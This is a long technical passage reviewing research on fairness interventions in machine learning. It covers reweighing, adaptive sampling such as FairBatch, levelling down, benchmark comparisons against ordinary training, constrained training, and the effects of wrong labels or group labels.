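Rebalancing can narrow the gap between groups by improving predictions for the worse-served group, by worsening them for the better-served group, or by doing both. Researchers can rarely tell from real datasets what determines which of these happens, because groups usually differ in size, base rate and difficulty at once. In simulations and controlled experiments, they can change one of these factors at a time.

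### Moving missed cases from one group to another

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested fixed reweighing with Kamiran and Calders' weights on a simulated medical prediction task. Each dataset had 10,000 people, of whom a fifth or a half belonged to group A and the rest to group B. The base rate of the condition was 10% in group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. For each of the six combinations of group size and base rate, they generated 3,000 datasets and trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights.

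The table shows the results for logistic regression on held-out data when group A was the minority. The last two columns give the changes as numbers of people in a population of 2,000 minority and 8,000 majority members.

| Minority's base rate | Gap in miss rates | Minority's miss rate | Majority's miss rate | Missed cases, minority | Missed cases, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 10.3 to 2.1 points | +6.1 points | −2.1 points | +16 | −17 |
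| 7% | 15.8 to 2.6 points | −11.2 points | +2.0 points | −16 | +16 |

In the first row, the minority was the better-served group before reweighing, with a miss rate of 30.7% against 41.0% for the majority. Reweighing raised the minority's rate to 36.8%, which means 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. This rise accounts for 74% of the reduction in the gap. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with every classifier, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would see an improvement and not notice that the minority's miss rate had risen.

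The minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points with all six classifiers. With a decision tree, reweighing turned a gap of only 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

Small groups are affected more because reweighing pulls every group towards the overall base rate, which lies close to the majority's. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, Ionescu and colleagues show that the weights shift a group's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it) by

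$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g},$$

where $p$ is the overall base rate and $p_g$ the group's. With a minority at 13.5%, $p$ is 10.7%, so the shift is −0.26 for the minority and +0.08 for the majority. The model then predicts "positive" for minority members only if their true risk is above about 57%, while for majority members 48% is enough.

How much of this applies to adaptive sampling depends on the sampler's target. With equal opportunity as the target on the same data, FairBatch would draw majority positives more often and minority positives less often, because the majority has the higher miss rate. This assumes that the mean losses rank the groups in the same order. The weight of each minority positive would again change more, because minority positives make up 2.7% of the data and majority positives 8%, and FairBatch keeps their combined share of the batch fixed. Moving one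 percentage point of the batch from minority to majority positives multiplies the weight of each majority positive by 1.125 and the weight of each minority positive by 0.63. FairBatch would also keep adjusting the sampling to close the last 2.1 points of the gap.

The published averages imply that the unweighted model misclassifies 7.4% of the minority and 6.7% of the majority, so a sampler that responds to overall error would draw the minority more often. It would add minority positives and negatives in their existing proportions, so the minority's base rate in the batches would stay at 13.5%. The minority's predicted risks would change little as long as both groups remained in the batches.

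The simulation is simpler than most real data because the group label was the classifiers' only information about group membership, whereas real inputs often contain other clues.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Drawing a group more often helps only if the network needs examples from that group in particular. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning networks on datasets of constant size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives. The table gives the average gain over the full range when they fine-tuned the whole network.

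| Task | How they divided the data | Gain from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.4 points |
| | Under or over 60 | 0.9 points |
| | Front or side view | 3.4 points |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 points |
| | Source of the images | 12.9 points |
| Online comments | Mention of gender | 2.3 points |
| | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 points |

Dividing the skin images at random gave a gain of −1.0 points, so differences of about a point on those images mean little. On chest X-rays, a network fine-tuned only on men did about as well on women as one fine-tuned only on women.

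How differently the network represented the groups internally predicted how much they benefited from a larger share of the training data. If the network represents sick women and sick men in the same way, it can apply what it learns from one group to the other. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or that the original network performed badly on, did not consistently benefit from a larger share, which is a problem for samplers that choose groups by their losses.

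Alloula and colleagues measure this separation, $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), comparing people with the same label. They prove that, when only the last layer is retrained and the base rates stay fixed, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most

$$4\varepsilon+\text{the change in overall accuracy}.$$

The bound is loose. In a test with handwritten digits, the separation between low and high digits was 0.17, for which the bound allows a change of 68 points. The experiments are better evidence. Forcing a network to represent front and side X-ray views more similarly removed the gain from a larger share of the data, though accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

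Gains were almost ten times as large in networks trained from scratch, so the effects in the table are small partly because of what those networks had already learned. Drawing the same people more often should also help less than these experiments suggest, because a group with a larger share in the experiments also had more distinct people. The theorem does not cover FairBatch's changes to the balance of positives and negatives within a group.

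Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, also found that the sex balance of the training data affected how well networks classified skin lesions in men and women. They trained networks on seven mixes of patients, from all male to all female, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. Mostly male data favoured men. With balanced data, the standard network ranked malignant lesions above benign ones about equally well for both sexes. Data that were 75% or 95% female did not favour women. Only all-female data did, and by less than all-male data favoured men.

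For age, by contrast, results were best for patients aged 50 or under and tended to decline with age, whether the training data were mostly young, balanced or mostly old. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide signs of disease. A sampler that always chose the age group with the worst results could therefore keep drawing the oldest patients without closing the gap. The study was exploratory, with five runs per mix and no significance tests, and the mostly old training set was half the size of the mostly young one.

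Dataset size may explain why other studies disagree. Raumanns and colleagues trained their networks on about 3,500 images. They contrast their result with that of a commercial skin cancer network, which was trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, and showed no significant difference between the sexes.

### Levelling down

In the reweighing simulation, one group lost and another gained, but some methods narrow a gap while making predictions worse for everyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, blame the way the task is usually defined, as shrinking the gap while preserving as much accuracy as possible, without requiring that any group benefit.

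Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested seven kinds of fairness method, including oversampling, on photographs of celebrities. Every existing method lowered average accuracy over 13 labels for both women and men. The gaps between them shrank because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

Zietlow and colleagues trace this to networks that fit their training data and so have almost no gap between groups on that data to correct. Making such a network worse overall can still narrow the gap on new images, since a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly. They therefore recommend judging methods by worst-group accuracy.

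Their own remedy combines adaptive sampling with synthetic images. After each training step, the program finds the group with the worst results on held-out data. It picks a photograph from that group and several similar ones with the same label, blends them with an image generator and adds the result to an extended training set. Later batches come partly from this set and partly from the original photographs. The table gives averages over 32 labels, and its lower half uses four groups that combine gender and the true label.

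| Groups and training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 | Ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 |
| | Synthetic images for all | 89.6% | 85.9% | 24.7 |
| | Synthetic images for the worst group | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 |
| Four groups, 160,000 | Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 |
| | Synthetic images for all | 87.3% | 61.8% | 21.9 |
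| | Synthetic images for the worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 |

With two groups, choosing the worst group made no difference. Accuracy rose slightly but the gap widened, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a small improvement. With four groups and 160,000 photographs, choosing the worst group accounted for nearly all of the 6.3-point gain, but accuracy worsened for other people and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The comparison does not include adaptive sampling from the original photographs alone, so it cannot show whether the synthetic images were necessary.

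*Fair Without Leveling Down* reports a similar problem with groups defined by several attributes at once. It scores methods on each group's performance as well as on the differences between groups. By that measure, several popular methods that act during training did no better than a simple baseline.

### When the model cannot see the group

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study levelling down in the best possible classifier for an entire population, with and without a limit on the gap, so that neither a flawed algorithm nor limited data can affect the result. They find that the outcome depends on whether the classifier can use the sensitive attribute when it makes a decision.

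If a classifier can use a different decision threshold for each group, the best way to meet a limit on disparity between groups is to raise the threshold for the advantaged group, lower it for the disadvantaged group, or both. The rate that the fairness measure compares then never falls for the disadvantaged group and never rises for the advantaged group.

If it cannot, both rates can fall. Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants. A strong file is held by 300 of the men and 100 of the women, and 60% of each group would repay. The other 200 men and 400 women have a weak file, and 20% of each group would repay. The bank makes the fewest errors by approving everyone with a strong file, which means approving 60% of men and 20% of women. Suppose it must now cut that gap from 40 points to 20.

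| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the gap | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Limit of 20 points, gender visible | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Limit of 20 points, gender hidden | 30% | 10% | 40 |

To narrow the gap in approval rates between men and women, a bank that can see gender rejects 100 men with strong files. A bank that cannot see gender has to reject a random half of the applicants with strong files, including 50 women. Yang and colleagues call such women masked candidates, because they belong to the disadvantaged group but resemble the advantaged one. Approving people with weak files would also narrow the gap, but it would cause more errors. If 45% of the people with weak files repaid instead of 20%, approving some of them would cause fewer errors than rejecting people with strong files, and approval rates would rise for both women and men.

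Approving more people does not always benefit them. Yang and colleagues prove that when the classifier takes group membership as an input, the share of approved applicants who are truly qualified never rises in the disadvantaged group. In lending, this can mean more defaults and damaged credit records.

The theory concerns limits on the gap, and no sampler is guaranteed to reach these best classifiers. It is still relevant to sampling, because a sampler needs group information only during training, and the finished network may have to work without it. For example, Yang and colleagues point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders from explicitly using race or gender to decide who gets a loan.

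### Gaps that cannot close for free

Even a model that can see the group may be unable to help the worse-served one. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers a group whose error cannot fall below some level $e$ under any rule. Let $r$ be everyone else's error divided by this group's error, so that $r=1$ means equality. For $r\le1$, the overall error is at least

$$r\,e.$$

Overall error is at least $r\,e$ because it is an average of the group's error, which is at least $e$, and everyone else's error, which is $r$ times the group's.

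Suppose the harder group makes up 10% of the population and its error cannot go below 20%, while everyone else's can be as low as 5%. The lowest overall error is then 6.5%. Equalizing the groups' errors would raise the overall error to at least 20% without helping the harder group. Min-max fairness, however, allows everyone else to stay at 5%.

Than proves the same inequality when the limit comes from the type of model. If a linear classifier cannot get below 20% error for a group but a larger network can, changing the model may close the gap without increasing error for other groups, whereas changing the sampling would not.

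Another theorem concerns learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. Than interprets it as showing that no algorithm can guarantee fairness for every possible population, but the main bound is weaker. In the worst case, the expected ratio of the two groups' errors is at least one quarter, with the denominator kept from falling below a set minimum. Equal errors would give a ratio of one.

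These results leave room for improvements that harm no group. If the network does badly on a group because it has seen too few of its members, new examples can help that group. If the model is inefficient, better training can help everyone. But reducing disparity must lower accuracy for some group when the worse-served group is already at its minimum error, or when the goal is demographic parity and accurate labels show different base rates.

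### When the labels record past discrimination

The losses of accuracy described so far are measured against the recorded labels, which may themselves be unjust. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of US mortgage lending, where Black applicants have historically been less likely to get a loan than equally qualified white applicants. A model trained on reweighted records may approve more Black applicants and so agree less often with lenders' past decisions. Part of the measured loss of accuracy then comes from correcting those decisions. Accepting the loss makes most sense when the label records someone's decision, such as "approved", and there is outside evidence that the decisions were unfair.

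Medical records can mislead in the same way. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, which clinics may under-record among ethnic minorities because women in these groups are less likely to be screened and treated. If a minority's true rate is higher and the records are accurate, reweighing causes the model to miss more cases, as in the simulation. If the records leave out many of the minority's cases, its rate appears lower, and reweighing raises its predicted risk.

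The correction may still be far too small. Suppose a minority that is a fifth of the population has a true rate of 13.5%, but clinics record only half of its cases. Its recorded rate is just under 7%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighing would raise the minority's rate in the training data only to the overall recorded rate of just over 9%, not to 13.5%, because the weights depend only on what the clinics recorded.

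## Independent benchmarks against ordinary training

Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary training is tuned too little in many fairness papers, which can make a new method look better than it is. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, compares ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets. For each method on each dataset, they used an automatic search to try 100 to 200 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the method's own options. The project took over 10,000 GPU hours.

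FairBatch is not among the 13 methods, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. The most similar methods in the benchmark are fixed resampling, Group DRO and Fair Influential Sampling (FIS). FIS estimates how each candidate example would affect accuracy and fairness on validation data, then adds the most useful examples to the training set.

### Choosing which models to compare

A search over 100 settings produces 100 models. Tan and colleagues choose one in two stages, using each group's accuracy on validation images.

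The first stage picks a baseline from the ordinary networks. Suppose one network has an accuracy of 88% for women and 80% for men, a second has 86% and 84%, and a third has 82% and 85%. The best accuracies are then 88% for women and 85% for men. No network reaches both, but the second comes closest, at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx2.2$ percentage points, so it becomes the baseline.

In the second stage, they compare each fairness method's models with that baseline, in this order:

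1. If any models are better for both groups, they take the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, they look for models that help the worse-served group at the other group's expense, and again take the smallest gap.
3. If every remaining model is worse for both groups, they take the one closest to the baseline.

They never choose a model that helps the better-served group and harms the other. In the example, they would choose a model with 87% for women and 85% for men over one with 85% for both, even though the second has no gap. The no-harm rule is a preference, so a method still gets an entry in the results if none of its models meets it.

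### Resampling, Group DRO, FIS and augmentation

Each table cell gives the gap between the two groups in points, then the result for the worse-served group. Both figures measure accuracy, except for the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where they measure AUC multiplied by 100. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset, task and groups | Ordinary training | Fixed resampling | Group DRO | FIS | Random augmentation |
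|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, by gender | 6.76, 83.8 | 6.98, 83.4 | 6.31, 83.5 | 8.94, 79.3 | 6.80, 83.9 |
| UTKFace: gender, by race | 2.26, 91.8 | 2.56, 91.6 | 2.44, 91.4 | 2.48, 90.9 | 2.34, 92.2 |
| FairFace: ethnicity, by gender | 0.87, 66.3 | 1.90, 64.5 | 0.60, 65.2 | 1.53, 64.6 | 1.44, 67.7 |
| Facet: visible face, by gender | 4.31, 64.3 | 4.48, 64.1 | 4.08, 64.1 | 5.33, 63.5 | 3.78, 64.9 |
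| HAM10000: malignancy, by age | 4.11, 84.7 | 3.52, 84.8 | 4.98, 84.0 | 3.11, 83.0 | 4.99, 84.7 |
| Fitz17k: malignancy, by skin type | 2.92, 88.4 | 3.62, 89.0 | 1.92, 90.1 | 3.06, 87.0 | 2.51, 90.2 |
| Waterbirds: species, by background | 2.87, 84.2 | 4.98, 84.9 | 2.02, 84.5 | 2.09, 82.7 | 3.14, 84.5 |

Fixed resampling widened the gap on six of the seven datasets. Most of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs, and only those on FairFace and Waterbirds clearly exceed it. Resampling therefore appears to have made little difference to the accuracy gap on most of the demographic datasets. It also added no computing time.

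Group DRO narrowed the gap between groups on five datasets, but on CelebA, FairFace and Facet it did so because the better-served group lost more than the worse-served group, which also lost a little. Fitz17k is the only dataset where Group DRO improved results for both groups on the test images. Tan and colleagues count five datasets where it made both groups worse.

The worse-served group did worse with FIS than with ordinary training on every dataset. The comparison may be partly unfair to FIS, because its inventors designed it to choose which unlabelled examples to label. To fit it into the benchmark, Tan and colleagues trained the network on part of the data and let FIS pick additions from the rest, so the network may have learned from fewer images than it did with the other methods.

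The most reliable improvement came from RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images and ignores group membership. Overall performance rose on all seven datasets, and the worse-served group gained on six and held level on HAM10000. Tan and colleagues write that augmentation consistently improves parity between groups, but the accuracy gap narrowed on only two datasets. The stronger argument for augmentation is that no group did worse. It may have done better than resampling because it gives the network new variants of an image instead of repeats.

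Picking the best of 100 or more settings also favors settings that did well by chance. In Tan and colleagues' validation results, Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, appeared to help both groups on all seven datasets, but on the test images it helped both on only two. The validation and test images agreed on whether both groups improved, both got worse, or one improved while the other got worse on only three datasets for resampling, but on every dataset for RandAugment.

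### Why birds are easier than people

Resampling produced a large improvement only on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Tan and colleagues score equalised odds by taking the difference between groups in the share of correct predictions, averaging it over the true labels, and subtracting the result from 100. Resampling raised this score from 66.5 to 90.9, so the average difference fell from 33.5 points to 9.1.

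Yet the accuracy gap on the same dataset widened from 2.87 to 4.98 points. A network that classifies birds by their background gets landbirds on water and waterbirds on land wrong. Both backgrounds then contain many errors, so their overall accuracies can be similar even though the error rate for each species differs greatly between backgrounds. The running example also had equal accuracy but unequal miss rates.

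On the demographic datasets, resampling changed the equalised odds score by between −2.1 and +0.6 points in five of six cases. In the sixth, HAM10000, the score rose from 86.8 to 91.8. This gain is uncertain because Tan and colleagues also report a score of 88.2 for ordinary training on HAM10000, and the scores vary by about 3 points between runs.

The difference probably comes from what the network has to unlearn. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Drawing all four combinations of bird and background equally often removes that link, and the network loses little by ignoring the background because the bird itself contains enough information to identify it. Wavy hair, by contrast, may be harder to judge for one gender, and balancing the draws cannot change that. Tan and colleagues therefore advise against relying on Waterbirds as a test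 of fairness.

On the CelebA face dataset, resampling did not improve the equalised odds score, but GapReg, which penalises the gap between groups, raised it from 81.9 to 93.9. Overall accuracy fell by one point, and accuracy for the worse-served group fell by 0.6 points. This fits the theory that a constraint can change a model more than sampling can, though GapReg's score varied by almost 6 points between runs.

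### Simple balancing reconsidered

The contrast between birds and people affects how to read the best-known result in favour of fixed balancing. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared simple balancing with Group DRO on the three tasks Sagawa and colleagues used and on a fourth, spotting toxic comments, where the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or religion. They tried 50 settings per method and task, and ran each five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

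| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed resampling | Discarding | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

"Discarding" means cutting every group to the size of the smallest. On the three tasks other than the sentence pairs, Group DRO averages 81.3%, the same as fixed resampling, so adapting the weights during training did not raise the average.

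The smallest group of birds has 56 training images, so discarding images until all four groups were the same size left only 224 of 4,795. Yet the network trained on those 224 had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the rest of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues explain the exception, sentence pairs, by how rarely the shortcut applies. Words such as "never" make a contradiction more likely, but most second sentences contain none of them, so the network must learn the real task anyway. Discarding examples to balance the data leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 sentence pairs, while group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without losing so much data. They suggest that simple balancing may work only where a shortcut covers most of the data.

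Hair colour in CelebA has such a shortcut too. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. NH-Fair uses the same photographs, but the task is to predict wavy hair, and resampling did not improve results for the worse-served group. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Idrissi and colleagues grouped people by both gender and hair colour, while Tan and colleagues grouped them by gender alone. But equalised odds, which is measured within each hair type, did not improve in NH-Fair either.

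Balancing can also help when the groups are real social groups. On the toxic comments dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. In that dataset, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so a network can learn to treat the mention itself as evidence of toxicity. Whether balancing helps depends on whether the gap comes from an association that the network can do without. A developer can check for such an association by counting labels within each group, but the counts don't show whether the network relies on it.

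### How far tuning moves the baseline

Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for ordinary training on hair-colour classification. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on the same task by using a wider hyperparameter search and choosing models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO's best results in the two studies were similar, 88.3% and 86.9%. Its lead over ordinary training shrank from 47 points to 7, almost entirely because the baseline improved.

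The criterion used to select models affected worst-group accuracy more than the training method did. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for Group DRO, averaged over the four tasks. Switching from ordinary training to Group DRO had raised it by only 7 points on average. A developer who has group labels only for a small validation set can already get much of the benefit.

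NH-Fair shows the same sensitivity to the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. On CelebA, ordinary training had a gap of 6.76 points with plain stochastic gradient descent and 7.89 with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. That difference is five times the change from resampling. A researcher who trained the baseline with Adam and a new method with stochastic gradient descent could report a narrower gap even if the new method did nothing.

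Even Tan and colleagues' baseline could have been stronger. Their main search covered only those two optimisers. In a separate test of ordinary training on Fitz17k, switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, raised the worse-served group's AUC from 88.4 to 90.5, above the 90.2 for RandAugment. On Waterbirds, halving the batch size from 256 to 128 raised the equalised odds score of ordinary training from 66.5 to 75.7. Resampling still scored much higher, at 90.9, but its lead fell from about 24 points to 15.

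### Constrained training on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) tested hard fairness constraints with algorithms that other researchers had proposed but nobody had implemented. The task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000 a year, using census records for 17,917 people and a small network that was not given race as an input. The constraint limited the difference in mean loss between white and non-white people, which is the same kind of difference FairBatch uses to adjust its batches.

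The three algorithms handle the constraint differently:

- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step, to find a direction that lowers the loss without pushing an approximate version of the constraint past its limit.
- SSL-ALM uses Lagrange multipliers and a squared penalty, and keeps the weights close to a running average of their recent values.
- Switching Subgradient measures the constraint on a batch. If the difference is within a tolerance, it takes a step to lower the loss, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the difference.

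The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. For comparison, it includes a penalty from Buyl and colleagues' FAIRRET and a version of SSL-ALM without the running average. Lower is better in every column. Sufficiency means that people who receive the same prediction are equally likely to be truly positive, whatever their group.

| Method | Error | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Sufficiency |
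|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| FAIRRET penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| SSL-ALM without averaging | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

SSL-ALM offers the best trade-off, reducing disparity in equalised odds by 30% while raising error by 1.4 points. Kliachkin and colleagues also recommend the version without averaging, but on new data its sufficiency score was more than three times as bad as that of ordinary training. Stochastic Ghost reduced disparity on average, but its results varied widely between runs.

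Switching Subgradient is the most instructive case for batch selection. It kept the difference in losses between groups smaller than any other method, but its predictions were no fairer than those of ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues suggest that their settings made it favour low loss over the constraint, but this is hard to reconcile with how well it met the constraint. A simpler explanation is that groups can have similar mean losses but different error rates. A batch sampler could fail to make predictions fairer for the same reason.

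No standard method exists because no algorithm comes with a guarantee for this problem. The program can only estimate the loss and the constraint from batches, the constraint is an inequality, and a typical network's loss is neither convex nor smooth. Of the algorithms that Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed, only the three they tested allow for noisy estimates of an inequality constraint. Their guarantees hold only under narrower conditions: linear constraints for SSL-ALM, smooth functions for Stochastic Ghost, and functions that are close to convex in a technical sense for Switching Subgradient.

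In a second test, with five marital-status groups in Virginia, a well-tuned penalty did about as well as the three algorithms. However, finding the right penalty strength took extra work, and the limit for divorced people eventually failed to hold on the test data.

### Earlier rounds, and what the benchmarks miss

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) had already reported NH-Fair's main finding. It compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets and found no significant improvement in fairness over ordinary training. It also found that the rule for selecting models significantly affected fairness. *FFB* (2023) covers methods that act during training, and ABCFair (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) covers tabular data. Tan and colleagues criticise both benchmarks for too little tuning, which weakens any ranking of methods based on them.

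"No significant improvement" can also mean that a test was too noisy to detect one. On HAM10000, the gap varied between runs by 2.1 points under ordinary training and 2.7 under resampling. With five runs each, the two methods would have to differ by about 3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap under ordinary training was only 4.1 points, so resampling could have halved it without producing a significant result.

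NH-Fair's selection rule also puts some methods at a disadvantage. It compares models by each group's accuracy, so a sampler designed to improve equal opportunity could produce a model that does very well on that measure, only for the rule to select another with a smaller accuracy gap. A fair test of FairBatch would select models by the measure FairBatch is designed to improve, while still checking that no group loses accuracy.

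Most NH-Fair datasets consist of faces, and the main results divide people into two groups by one attribute. In a small additional test on UTKFace, Tan and colleagues grouped people by both race and age and found that disparities between these narrower groups can be severe, though careful tuning reduced them considerably. They also added RandAugment to Group DRO. On UTKFace, the combination reduced the gap from 2.26 points under ordinary training to 1.60 and improved accuracy for the worse-served group. On HAM10000, it reduced the gap from 4.11 to 3.37, but the worse-served group's AUC fell from 84.7 to 84.0.

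## Wrong labels, unknown groups and private data

Adaptive samplers usually need each training example's label and group to measure each group's loss. The benchmark datasets provide both for every example, but in practice either can be wrong or missing, and people may not want to disclose their group.

### When wrong labels look like poor service

Suppose clerical errors in the running example mark 25 of the 400 negative women as positive, so that 125 women and 300 men are now labelled positive. A model that judged everyone correctly would appear to miss 20% of these women and none of the men, so FairBatch would draw these women more often. A batch of 200 would at first contain 25 of them, including five with the wrong label. At FairBatch's upper limit, it would contain 85, including 17 with the wrong label. The measured gap could close only if the network learned the wrong labels or began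 to miss positive men.

Data-cleaning methods make the opposite assumption, that a high loss signals a wrong label. Iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM) keeps only the $\tau n$ examples with the lowest losses, where $\tau$ is the share of labels believed to be correct. Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, show how this can harm a small group. In the COMPAS data, the smallest group defined by gender and label had the highest loss at every epoch, so cleaning would discard its members first. When they corrupted 10% of the training labels, cleaning raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but widened the gap in equalised odds from 12.3 to 14.5 points.

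### Cleaning within quotas

Roh and colleagues combine cleaning with FairBatch. In each epoch, their program:

1. sorts the training examples by loss, lowest first;
2. goes down the list and accepts each example unless the selection is full or the example's group has used up its quota for that label;
3. draws batches from the selection, sampling a group more heavily if it has fallen short of its quota; and
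4. adjusts the quotas with FairBatch's rule.

If $S_y$ is the set of selected examples with label $y$, and $S_{y,a}$ the part of it from group $a$, the quota is

$$|S_{y,a}|\le\lambda_{y,a}\,|S_y|.$$

With two groups, a maximum share for men also sets a minimum share for women, so cleaning cannot remove mostly women. Finding the exact best selection is a hard combinatorial problem, so the program uses a greedy shortcut. This shortcut lets a group exceed its quota by up to the number of places still empty. Without that allowance, it could never accept the first example, because that example would make up 100% of the selection for its label.

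The researchers tested the method with logistic regression, over five runs. They flipped 10% of the training labels, either where this would reduce accuracy most or within a single group, and kept the test labels correct. The table shows results on synthetic data with flips in one group. The researchers measured the gap in demographic parity as they did for FairBatch, by each group's distance from the overall rate.

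| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| Cleaning only | 71.9% | 28.7 points |
| FairBatch only | 52.6% | 8.2 points |
| Cleaning, then FairBatch | 70.4% | 6.7 points |
| Cleaning within quotas | 72.0% | 3.9 points |

FairBatch alone narrowed the gap but was less accurate than ordinary training. On AdultCensus, however, it had a smaller gap than the combined method in three of four tests.

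The method also did not repair all the damage from wrong labels. On COMPAS, with label flips chosen to harm accuracy, it reduced the equalised-odds gap to 4.4 points, but its accuracy was only 52.1%, compared with about 68% for ordinary training on the original labels. A rival method, FR-Train, reached 62.0% using a correctly labelled validation set of about 380 records. When that set was as corrupted as the training data, FR-Train's accuracy fell to 50.2%. Checking a few hundred labels by hand may therefore help more than improving the selection rule. Roh and colleagues also gave their program the true value of $\tau$, which a developer would have to estimate.

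### When the group label is wrong

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025), in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, observe that weighting and discarding both rely heavily on well-labelled groups. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, work out what happens when the class labels are right but a share $p$ of the group attributes, such as gender, are wrong. They consider two small groups, each with a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and two large ones, each with $\frac12-\pi_0$. Each small group then appears to have the share

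$$r=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right).$$

If a developer balances the four recorded groups, the true share of each small group is not 25% but

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4r}+\frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\frac12-r\right)}.$$

The table's middle column gives this formula's results for small groups of 2% each. The last column gives worst-group accuracy in their test on the celebrity hair-colour task, where they retrained only the last layer on balanced data and averaged ten models.

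| Wrong group labels | True share of each small group after balancing | Worst-group accuracy, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 77.3% |

A few errors do so much harm because they move people from a large group into a small one. The retraining data had about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. If 5% of the gender labels are wrong, the group labeled as blond men will contain about 72 women and 86 men. Any sampler that draws from this group will pick women almost half the time.

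An adaptive sampler also measures the gap on these mixed groups. If the network misses 40% of blond men and 10% of blond women, the recorded groups will have miss rates of about 26% and 10%. The measured gap is then about 16 points instead of the true 30, so a sampler with a tolerance could stop too soon.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with unlimited data, worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ rises, and falls equally whether groups are balanced by weighting or discarding examples. At $p=0.5$, balancing is no better than ordinary training. The size of the drop depends on how unequal the groups are. Wrong group labels made little difference on the bird photographs, where the retraining data already had equal numbers on land and water within each type of bird.

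Because recorded group labels can be wrong, one proposed method ignores them. It trains a deliberately restricted linear model, which tends to learn only shortcuts, and treats the examples this model gets wrong as the minority. It then trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. When classifying hair colour, the method reached 83.5% worst-group accuracy, which was higher than balancing achieved with 10% of the group labels wrong. It still needs correct group labels on a separate set to choose its settings.

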